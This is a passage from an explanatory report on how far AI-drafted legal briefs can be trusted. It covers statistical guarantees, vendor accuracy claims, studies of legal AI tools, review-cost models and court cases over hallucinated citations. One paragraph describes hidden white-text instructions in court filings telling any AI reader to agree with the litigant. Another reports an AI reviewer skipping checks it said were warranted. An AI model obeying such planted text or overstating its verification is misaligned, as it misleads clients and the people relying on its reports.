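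Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A draft has five claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the claim that scored 0.6 is false. The software deletes that claim and the true one that scored 0.4. If the false claim had scored 0.8, the software would have kept it. The guarantee is that, with at least the chosen probability, all the remaining claims in a text are true.

A 90% promise would be useless to this office, because 95% of its drafts already have no defects. Even if every defect were a false claim, about 474 of the 499 old drafts would score zero, so the 450th smallest score would be zero and the software would delete nothing. For a 99% promise, the office would use the 495th smallest score, which is higher than the scores of most of the 25 or so defective drafts. The number of drafts with a false claim would fall from 500 a year to at most about 100. But language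 models often assign high confidence to false claims, so a threshold this high might also delete many true ones. A 99.9% promise would need at least 999 old drafts, all marked claim by claim.

A vendor who offers such a guarantee should say how much text survives, because an empty page would also satisfy it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) reports that Mohri and Hashimoto kept a significant proportion of the original output, and it develops their method further.

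The later paper, from 2025, deals with arguments whose claims depend on one another. If the software deletes the interest rate from a brief but keeps the amount of interest owed, each remaining statement may be true, but a reader can't see how that amount was calculated. The 2025 method is therefore designed to keep a set of claims that is coherent as well as factual. Factuality is measured against a known body of knowledge, so any error there carries over into the guarantee. Neither method restores missing facts, and either can delete the fact that decides the case.

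### A promise about the average case

The ranking argument requires that the new case could have been any one of the 500, so that every position in the ranking is equally likely. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. As with a measured defect rate, a new law or a new model version can undermine the promise, and so can staff who use the system only for cases they find difficult. The ranges keep the same width when this happens, so the office has to notice the change itself and collect new calibration cases.

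Even when the assumption holds, the promise covers the cases as a whole. Suppose half of the office's 10,000 briefs concern easy claims and half concern hard ones. The cost range might be right for 99% of the easy claims and 81% of the hard ones:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.90

The office's ranges would miss the final cost in 50 easy cases and 950 hard ones. The 90% promise is true, but a client with a hard claim has nearly one chance in five of getting a wrong range. The range probably matters most for these claims.

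The office can reduce the problem by calibrating each group separately, with 499 old easy claims and 499 old hard ones. Each group then has its own threshold and its own 90% promise, and the ranges become narrower for easy claims and wider for hard ones. This works only for groups that staff can identify before they know the final cost. Within the hard group, the ranges might still miss the final cost much more often for claims that involve a foreign insurer. Smaller groups help, but each one needs its own calibration cases, and grouping cannot produce a promise about one particular brief.

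### Taking steps away from the model

The cheapest guarantees come from not letting the model do something that ordinary software can do reliably.

**Fixed formats.** The office can define the structure of a brief, including its headings, date fields and permitted severity grades. Before the model picks each token, software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break that structure. The model then can't leave out a heading or use a grade that isn't on the list, unless the draft reaches the length limit and stops early. It can still choose the wrong grade, and if the list has no "cannot determine" option, it has to guess when the grade is unclear.

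**Copied quotations.** If the model gives only a location, such as lines 12 to 15 of a police report, software can insert those lines from the stored file. This rules out invented sources and altered wording. The chosen lines may still be irrelevant, the next line may qualify or contradict them, or the report itself may be wrong.

The model can identify the entries to add, and code can do the addition. This rules out arithmetic errors, but the model can still choose a wrong entry, such as a returned deposit, which the code will then include in the total. To keep deposits out of the total, the office has to record them separately and have the code exclude them. If this removes the 300 deposit errors and doesn't affect the other 200 defective drafts, the defect rate falls from 5% to 2% without any change to the model.

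All three depend on ordinary software, which can have bugs. But this code is usually short, and engineers can test it thoroughly or prove that it meets its specification. Unlike the model, it also behaves the same way in every brief.

### Sorting the contents of one brief

Consider a brief about a delivery van damaged in a collision. It contains these parts:

| Part of the brief | What the office can promise | What could still be wrong |
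|---|---|---|
| Case number | It appears in the court register | It belongs to another case |
| Quotation from the police report | It matches the stored report word for word | It is misleading out of context |
| Total of the repair bills | It is the exact sum of the selected entries | One bill is for a different van |
| "The claim is in time" | It follows from the two dates and the encoded rule | One of the dates is wrong |
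| Range for the final cost | It is right in at least 90% of cases like the calibration cases | This case is one of the other 10% |
| Account of the collision | Every claim has support in at least 99% of such accounts | An important fact is missing |
| Severity grade | It is one of the permitted grades | It is too lenient |
| Recommendation to settle for £9,000 | It appears under the right heading | It is bad advice |

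The office can prove the promises in the first four rows if people have checked the specifications and the translated rule. For the next two, it can only bound the failure rate. The guarantee for a whole brief is weaker when it relies on several bounds, because the failure rates can add up. If the failure rate is 10% for the cost range and 1% for the account of the collision, the office can promise only that both are right in at least 89% of briefs.

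For the last two rows, the office can prove only something trivial. Conformal prediction could turn the severity grade into a short list, such as "moderate or serious". In at least 90% of cases, the list would contain the grade that a panel of senior staff would choose. The guarantee covers only agreement with the panel, and someone still has to choose a grade from the list. The list will also tend to be longest in the cases where staff most need help.

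The recommendation is harder still. The office has no record of correct recommendations to calibrate against, because settled claims never reach a judgment. The model also had to select which facts to mention, and no rule can list in advance every fact that might matter. Suppose the van's driver told the police that the brakes had failed a week earlier, and the draft leaves this out. A reviewer who reads the police report could find that £9,000 is far too much to offer, even if every number and claim in the draft is correct and every quotation is exact.

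## Judging a claim that an AI system makes no errors

A vendor may offer the office much more than these partial guarantees. It might describe its drafting system as "99.9% accurate", or say that it never hallucinates. The office can't judge such a claim until it knows what the vendor counted, so it should ask:

1. Which errors count? An invented source surely does, but a real source that doesn't support the sentence may not.
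2. What inputs did the vendor test, and is the rate per claim, per answer or per document?
3. Who decided whether an output was wrong?
4. How many outputs did they examine, and how did they choose them?
5. Which version of the system produced those outputs?
6. Did people correct the outputs before anyone counted the errors?

The 99.9% might mean, for instance, that customers complained about one brief in a thousand after their own staff had corrected the drafts. In that case, 5% of the drafts could still have had defects before review.

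### The Pieces Technologies settlement

On 18 September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", two ways of writing the same rate. Four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data to summarise.

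The attorney general alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals, in breach of the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied this, saying in a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement included no finding that the figures were false, and Pieces paid no penalty.

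For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its software's outputs, it must explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products and not misrepresent their accuracy or how it tests them. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it could ask the attorney general to rescind the agreement after one year.

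The advertised figure covered only severe hallucinations, which shows why the definition matters. Pieces said it had used an independently developed classification because the industry had no standard one. A summary with a wrong but harmless date might not count toward the figure, whereas the office would treat as a defect any error that its owner would send back.

"Per 100,000" also needs a unit. If Pieces meant 100,000 summaries, it would need about 300,000 audited summaries without a severe error to support the claim at 95% confidence. If it meant 100,000 statements and each summary contained 50 of them, the claim would allow a severe error in one of every 2,000 summaries. The duty to disclose would let a hospital find out which unit Pieces meant. Under the auditor option, a hospital might learn only that someone had confirmed the rate, and not what "severe" meant.

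### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

AI legal research tools usually search a database of cases and statutes, then give the passages they find to a language model. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and its rival LexisNexis advertised that Lexis+ AI delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims with 202 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong.

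Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. The other 52 asked for simple facts or contained a false assumption. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. A fourth reviewer, who had seen only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

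| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database, but Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer of the questions, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23%. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, mainly because so many of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, almost half of its answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

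Many of the errors involved real sources. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court ruling as holding the opposite of what it held. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company explained that "linked" means the user can open the citation through a hyperlink, and that it could not validate citations without a link. This is a narrower promise than many readers would take from "hallucination-free". Like the office's guarantee that a case number appears in the court register, it does not rule out citing a real case that is the wrong one. LexisNexis also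 promoted the study's comparison with its rival in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. The researchers had asked three times for access to the intended product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and the company had refused. The company then gave them access, and the tool hallucinated on a third of the questions. Thomson Reuters replied that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never asked, and that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on actual use.

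Both results could be right, because the tests used different questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult ones and say that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers receive a hallucinated answer in practice. Their study is good evidence against a claim that hallucinations never happen, which a few clear examples are enough to refute, but weaker evidence about how many errors a particular law firm should expect. Thomson Reuters' figure may be closer to ordinary use, but the company ran the test itself, and 90% accuracy still means that about one answer in ten is inaccurate.

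### What later tests have found

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since released newer products, as LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out, so the 2024 rates may not apply to their current products. But a newer version isn't necessarily better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

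In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI gave 200 legal research questions to three specialist products and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. They scored 74% to 78% overall, a measure that also covered sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Graders could award part marks, so an 80% score doesn't mean one answer in five was wrong. Because the lawyers also fell short of 100%, an office should compare an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the work, not with a perfect score.

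Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the report. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all fifty US states. The study used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and did not depend on vendors volunteering. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported many provisions that weren't in the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that were.

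These figures need some caution. The government lawyers who compiled the answer key left out some real provisions. The researchers corrected the key when they scored STARA, a tool that some of them had helped develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They didn't recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so the uncorrected 83% is the fairer comparison. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters.

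*From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study covers particular tools and tasks. An office that wants a current error rate for its own work will usually have to measure it.

Thomson Reuters' own staff have made more modest claims than "nearly zero". Assie (2025) wrote for the company in *AI in Legal* that no AI system is entirely free of possible inaccuracies. A year earlier, Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, wrote in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that even at an error rate of 1%, people would need to check every answer. Nobody knows in advance which 1% of answers are wrong. Whether checking is worth the time also depends on what an error costs, but in Lijo's example checking was worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.85%.

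Dahn also argues that an error rate hides large differences in harm. He says a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little damage because a researcher notices it when reading the source. Magesh and colleagues consider a real but misleading citation potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because it is harder to spot. Dahn's argument depends on researchers reading the source carefully, so a vendor who relies on it is describing how the tool performs when a diligent user checks its output.

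### Accuracy claims and the FTC

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado over advertising that described its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and the product's model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The same problem could arise with a tool that drafts text, because an accuracy rate that held for one type of input might not hold for the type customers use.

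The FTC later made the order final. Workado may advertise the effectiveness of its detectors only if the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it when making the claim, and it must keep that evidence. As with Pieces, the order settled allegations. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI performance is still developing, but will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model.

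Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the FTC has continued to bring such cases while easing other kinds of AI enforcement. DLA Piper (2026) conclude from an action against CMG over its marketing services that businesses can benefit as well as individual consumers. Other recent FTC activity has less to do with error rates. A 2026 settlement with Air AI, reported by CFO Dive, concerned promises about earnings and refunds. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the agency's proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which concerns developers who change a model's outputs to comply with state laws.

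### A perfect score on 77 questions

Some claims of perfection come from a real test. In Ku's study of the Law School Admission Test, Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly under one set of instructions. The highest error rate that this result can't rule out at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 3.8%

If the same rate applied to the office's briefs, 380 of the 10,000 drafts would be defective. This is a realistic concern because the model did make errors on questions of the same kind, scoring at most about 99% on the 1,037 questions in Ku's larger set.

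The 3.8% bound also assumes that nobody chose the result because it was perfect. A model that errs on 2% of questions has a 21% chance of answering 77 in a row correctly. If eight such models take the test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 85%. A vendor who tries many models or instructions and advertises the best result should give the number of attempts or retest the winner on new questions.

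Even a much longer multiple-choice test would give the office no error rate for severity grades or recommendations.

### Asking the model for a guarantee

A reviewer might ask the model, "Can you guarantee that this total is right?" The model generates a reply such as "Yes, I guarantee it" in the same way it generated the total. Unless the system ran a check in between, the reply doesn't make the total any more likely to be right.

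A truthful answer would be no, followed by statements the reviewer can check against the file. For example, the system could answer, "No. I get £12,480 for the five payments on page 3, which you can confirm with a calculator. The file contains no bank statement, so I can't tell whether the list is complete."

Statements about the model's own work need more care. "I have verified every citation" is true only if the system looked up every citation, and the log should show whether it did. The model can repeat a defect rate that the office has measured and put in the model's instructions, such as "an audit found defects in 5% of drafts like this one", but it can't work out that rate from the draft alone.

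Developers ask their models for this kind of honesty. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to express neither more nor less confidence than they have. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

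Models don't always meet these aims. When OpenAI researchers introduced the SimpleQA questions in 2024, they asked several models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models were right more often when they were more confident, but they consistently overstated their confidence. A later test by Kalai and colleagues also suggests overconfidence. The models had negative scores under a three-point penalty for wrong answers, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right and that they would have scored higher by declining to answer any questions.

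Good calibration wouldn't be enough for the office either. If 5% of drafts had defects and the model rated every draft "95% likely to be free of defects", it would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help reviewers find the 500 defective drafts. Suppose it instead gave 1,000 drafts a 70% chance of being sound and the other 9,000 a chance of about 98%. If those figures were right, the first group would contain about 300 of the 500 defective drafts, and reviewers would know where to spend more time. The office can test the figures by recording the stated confidence for each audited draft and comparing it with what the auditors find.

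### Three claims rewritten

A vendor might claim, "Our research tool is hallucination-free." If the vendor's software checks only that each cited case exists, the evidence supports a narrower claim: "Every linked citation leads to a real case in our database. We have not measured how often the case supports the statement that cites it."

Suppose a vendor claims, "Our summaries contain fewer than one severe error per 100,000," and its evidence is an audit of 3,000 summaries that found no severe errors. The vendor could instead write: "Two doctors read 3,000 randomly chosen summaries from version 4.2, before any corrections by hospital staff, and found no error that could have changed a patient's treatment. At 95% confidence, the rate of such errors is below 0.1% for summaries like these. We did not count less serious errors." The 0.1% limit is 100 times the advertised one.

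An office might claim, "A person checks every brief, so our clients receive no errors." Based on its audit, it could instead say, "A member of staff reads every brief before release. Auditors checked 400 randomly chosen drafts before this reading and found defects in 20, which suggests a rate between 3.3% and 7.6%. We do not yet know how many of these defects the reading removes."

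## Setting up human review of drafts

A reviewer can remove a defect, miss it, or add a new one, for example by changing a correct total to match an outdated bill. The number of defective briefs the office releases therefore depends on the defect rate q, the catch rate s, and the share f of good drafts that reviewers spoil.

released defect rate = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f

The office's q is 5%. If reviewers catch 83% of the defective drafts and spoil none of the good ones, 85 briefs a year go out with a defect (0.05 × 0.17 × 10,000). If they also spoil one good draft in 200, so that f is 0.5%, about 48 more briefs go out with a defect.

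Those 48 are a modest price while the review removes 415 defects. But the number of spoiled drafts stays about the same as the model improves, while the number of defects left to remove falls. Review corrects a share qs of all drafts and spoils a share (1 − q)f, so it does more good than harm only if

q > f/(s + f) = 0.005/0.835 = 0.6%

If 0.2% of drafts were defective, the office would start with 20 bad ones. Reviewers would correct about 17 of them and spoil about 50 good ones, so about 53 defective briefs would go out, compared with 20 without review.

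The catch rate applies to whole drafts. If a draft has two unrelated defects and the reviewer has an 83% chance of finding each, the chance that the released brief has neither is 0.83², or 69%.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The 83% is not a measurement. It follows from the model of checking behind the 0.85% threshold in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by Lijo, an independent researcher. The model treats checking as a search and uses a formula that a US Navy research group published in 1946:

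s = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the number of minutes spent checking a draft, and κ (unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect if the draft has one. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of defective drafts in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each further five minutes, the reviewer catches 63% of the remaining defective drafts.

A defect that the reviewer catches takes R minutes to repair. One that the reviewer misses costs c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The expected cost of a brief, in minutes, is

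V + q(sR + (1 − s)c)

In Lijo's example, R is 10 and c is 600, so catching a defect saves 590 minutes. At the office's defect rate, the first minute of checking has about a 1% chance of finding a defect and so saves about 5.9 minutes on average. Later minutes save less, because a reviewer who has found nothing so far is increasingly likely to be reading a sound draft. It is best to stop when another minute of checking would save only one minute, which happens at

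V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R) = 5/590 = 0.85%

For a defect rate of 5%, this gives a best checking time of 8.9 minutes, which catches 83% of defects. If the defect rate is below q†, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

| Defect rate of drafts | Best checking time per brief | Catch rate | Released defects in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
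| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

The last column is surprising. A reviewer who follows the formula stops once the share of drafts with an undetected defect falls to q†, whatever it was at the start, so better drafts only let the reviewer stop sooner. If a new model cuts the defect rate from 5% to 2%, the office saves about 760 hours of checking a year but releases the same number of defective briefs. That number falls only when the drafts are good enough to go out unchecked.

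The office could keep checking for 8.9 minutes and release 34 defective briefs instead of 85, but each defect avoided would take about 15 hours of extra checking, and a defect in this example is equivalent to a loss of only ten hours. A manager who still thinks the extra checking is worthwhile has probably set c too low, perhaps by counting staff time and leaving out the harm to the client. If c is 1,200 minutes, the best checking time at a 5% defect rate is 12.4 minutes, and the office releases 42 defective briefs.

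Making defects easier to find is better still, and it doesn't require a better model. If linking every amount in the draft to the page it came from halves κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time falls to 6.2 minutes and released defects also fall, to 42.

### The cost of trusting the drafts too much

To use the formula, the reviewer must know the defect rate. If reviewers at the office think it is 0.5% when it is 5%, the formula gives a checking time of zero. They save about 9 minutes per brief in checking and repairs, but all 500 defective drafts go out. The extra defects lose the office about 25 minutes per brief, so the net loss is nearly 16 minutes per brief, or 2,600 hours a year. The office's record of drafting time will still look excellent because it doesn't include this loss.

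Overestimating the defect rate does less harm than underestimating it. Reviewers who think the rate is 50% check each brief for 20 minutes, for a net loss of about 7 minutes per brief, and release only about 8 defective briefs a year. If the office is unsure of its defect rate, it should assume a high one.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short drafts that each gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's report at a time, so checking a whole draft took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking everything is worthwhile if more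 than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose, but the increase was more abrupt than the formula predicts. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. It usually checked none at a 2% error rate, checked all nine about half the time at 5%, and always checked all nine at 10% and above.

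In another test, the true error rate was 30% but the instructions put it at 3%. The reviewing model then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the drafts still contained a wrong figure after review. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures remained. By the time values given in the instructions, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In many of those reviews, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the draft whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so the errors remained because it hadn't looked up those lines.

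This small experiment used one reviewer model, planted errors, and costs written into the instructions, so it can't show how people would behave. But it does give an office that uses AI reviewers a reason to set the list of checks in advance, instead of giving the reviewer an accuracy figure and letting it decide what to check.

The formula assumes that each draft has at most one defect, repairs always work and reviewers never spoil a draft. If spoiling a draft is as harmful as missing a defect, and reviewers spoil 0.5% of good drafts however long they take, checking at this office is worthwhile only above a defect rate of about 2.1%, rather than 0.85%. Lijo also tried other curves for how detection grows with time. With these, the number of released defects was no longer constant, but over-trust still never made the work slower or cleaner. The formula's own curve rises towards 100%, which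 can't be right for a fact missing from both the draft and the file, because rereading can't reveal it.

The least reliable number is κ, which is assumed to be five minutes and may be far too short for professional work. Lijo notes that experts in GDPval needed 109 minutes on average to review work that took 404 minutes to produce. If κ were 30 minutes at the office and c stayed at ten hours, q† would be 5.1%, and under the formula, the office would do no checking at all. The office should time its own reviewers before it relies on any row of the table.

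### What the reviewer has to see

Hopkins argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that "human review" can mean at least three separate controls. The reviewer must be able to see what matters, have a way to verify it, and know that the approved version is the one the organisation will use. Hopkins has worked in policing and investigations. The article is opinion rather than research, but recent court cases include failures of each kind.

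A review step that exists only in a policy is easy to skip. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy court that one of its motions contained AI hallucinations. A partner wrote that staff had not followed the firm's AI policies and that its separate citation review had missed the errors (letter reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm*, 2026). Lawyers from an opposing firm found them. The office should therefore write down the steps for reviewing each draft and have the software record that the reviewer completed them.

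A reviewer who sees only a finished brief can judge little beyond how well it reads, so the screen should show the draft beside the frozen case file, with a link from each claim to the page it cites. It should also show which passages the search returned, which software checks the draft passed or failed, and which fields the model left blank.

Even the case file can contain text that a model receives but a person can't see. Hopkins describes *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, in which a litigant hid tiny white text on the white background of court filings. Most of it was instructions for any AI system reading the file to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. A claimant could do the same to the office by adding an invisible instruction to grade the injury as serious. The reviewer needs to see the text the model received, with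 anything not visible on the page highlighted.

### Checking each claim against an outside source

Rereading a document can't establish that it is genuine. In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a self-represented man appealed an order on parenting time and child support, and had to give the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal a certified trial transcript. Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*, reports that the man's first transcript was incomplete and that the court let him file another. The second transcript named a real transcriber and carried what looked like her certification.

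The other side's lawyer, Lynn Connors, had ordered her own transcript. She compared the two and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber, who said she had neither prepared nor certified his version. He later admitted using AI tools and claimed that one had copied the certification from another file without his knowledge. On 12 August 2026 the court dismissed his appeal. LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers, quotes a passage in which Justice Gogan called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". She wrote that, without diligent counsel, the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record.

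Connors succeeded because she had a second source and because she asked the person whose name was on the certificate. The office can't do this for every page, but it can decide in advance which outside source settles each kind of claim:

| Claim in the draft | Source | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The original bill or bank record | Confirms that the bill belongs to this case |
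| Date of an event | A record made at the time, such as a police log | Compares it with the date in the draft |
| Quotation | The stored original | Reads the lines before and after it |
| Legal authority | The published judgment | Confirms that it supports the sentence citing it |
| Certificate or signature | The person or body named on it | Contacts them if much depends on it |
| Severity grade | The written scale | Finds the facts that justify the grade |
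| Recommendation | The whole case file | Looks for important facts that the draft omits |

Reviewers need to check quotations as well as citations. In the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), a lawyer cited real cases with correct references but attached quotations that don't appear in them. The judge suggested that this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". Lawyers in a New York federal case admitted a similar error in a statement reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025). Lead counsel had confirmed that every cited case was real and relevant, but nobody had compared the quotations with the judgments word for word.

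Software can make that comparison, although its warnings need checking too. In *Dixon v. Cartagena*, described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations to Make Accurate Representations"* (2026), a lawyer accused of inventing quotations replied with a list of forty supposed misquotations by the other side. He had used a citation-checking tool, which flagged, for example, a quotation that did not appear in the Supreme Court case *Bridge*. The other side said that they had quoted a different case and had mentioned *Bridge* only because it later overruled part of that case. A reviewer who changed the citation because of this warning would have introduced an error.

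### Choosing the drafts and the time

Spending 8.9 minutes on every brief would take about 1,480 hours a year, or 30 hours a week. The office can save time if it knows which drafts are more likely to be defective. In the earlier example, 9,000 routine cases had a defect rate of 3% and 1,000 complex ones had a rate of 23%. If defects are equally easy to find in both groups, the formula gives 6.3 minutes for a routine brief and 16.5 for a complex one. The office still releases 85 defective briefs, but it saves about 250 hours a year.

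Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, studied a similar choice for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income American households buy food. States can have experienced staff double-check cases before paying benefits, but staff can't check every detail. States can choose what to check by using a statistical model that scores each case by its risk of error, or a language model that reads the file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

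Chohlas-Wood simulated these methods with public records of past payment errors. Under the main assumptions, review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined the scores with AI flags. That ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. A reviewer without a flag was assumed to need 10 minutes to check one category, such as earned income, and to have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. With a flag, the reviewer needed 5 minutes and had an 80% chance of correcting the error. Nobody has measured these times and chances in a working system of this kind, but the combined method still cost less across a wide range of other values.

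In the simulation, Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could not detect income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. Once a case had a flag, the simulated reviewers checked only the flagged points. If the office worked this way, a reviewer could spend five minutes correcting a flagged date and never read an unsound recommendation.

A sensible rule would be for the office to fully review every complex case, every new type of case and every draft that fails a software check. Routine drafts would get a shorter review that always covers the recommendation. The office should also fully review a random sample of routine drafts, or it won't notice if routine drafts stop being low-risk.

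Managers have to allow for this time when they decide how many briefs a reviewer handles in a day. At 8.9 minutes each, 40 briefs take about six hours. If the target is 80, a reviewer has about four and a half minutes for each, and the formula gives a catch rate of 59%. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced person. That may still be worthwhile, but the office should know that it has moved the work to its most experienced staff.

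### Who may reject a draft

The reviewer should be able to stop a brief without asking the manager who is waiting for it. If a senior person overrules a rejection, the system should record that person's name and reasons. Whoever reviews the severity grade and the recommendation should also be able to write such a brief. A junior assistant can compare amounts with bills but may not know that £9,000 is a poor settlement.

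Giving a reviewer authority over a draft doesn't ensure that they check it. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) describes a San Diego court commissioner who signed a pet visitation order containing invented cases. An appeal court fined the lawyer who had repeatedly cited them, and warned judges to verify citations before signing.

The office also needs a rule for correcting rejected drafts. If staff ask the model to rewrite the whole brief, it may change passages the reviewer has already checked. It is safer to correct only the faulty passage, then have a person check the correction. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) reports on lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal court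 sanctioned a lawyer for hallucinated citations in an amended brief and again in the reply that followed it.

### Tying approval to one version

A reviewer can find every defect and still fail to protect the client if someone sends the wrong file. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal dealt with a petition full of false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. The lawyer, Barry Leff, told the court that he normally had AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the draft. He said he had done so this time and had removed the false citations, but that he had opened the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's original draft.

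The court had no evidence for this except his own statement, and held that it would not excuse him even if true, because he had a duty to verify the citations in the document he filed. It referred him to the Florida Bar. Lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, had offered a similar explanation a year earlier. According to Michigan Public (2025), one of them said that his colleague had "mistakenly filed" a draft, and the judge fined them $3,000 each.

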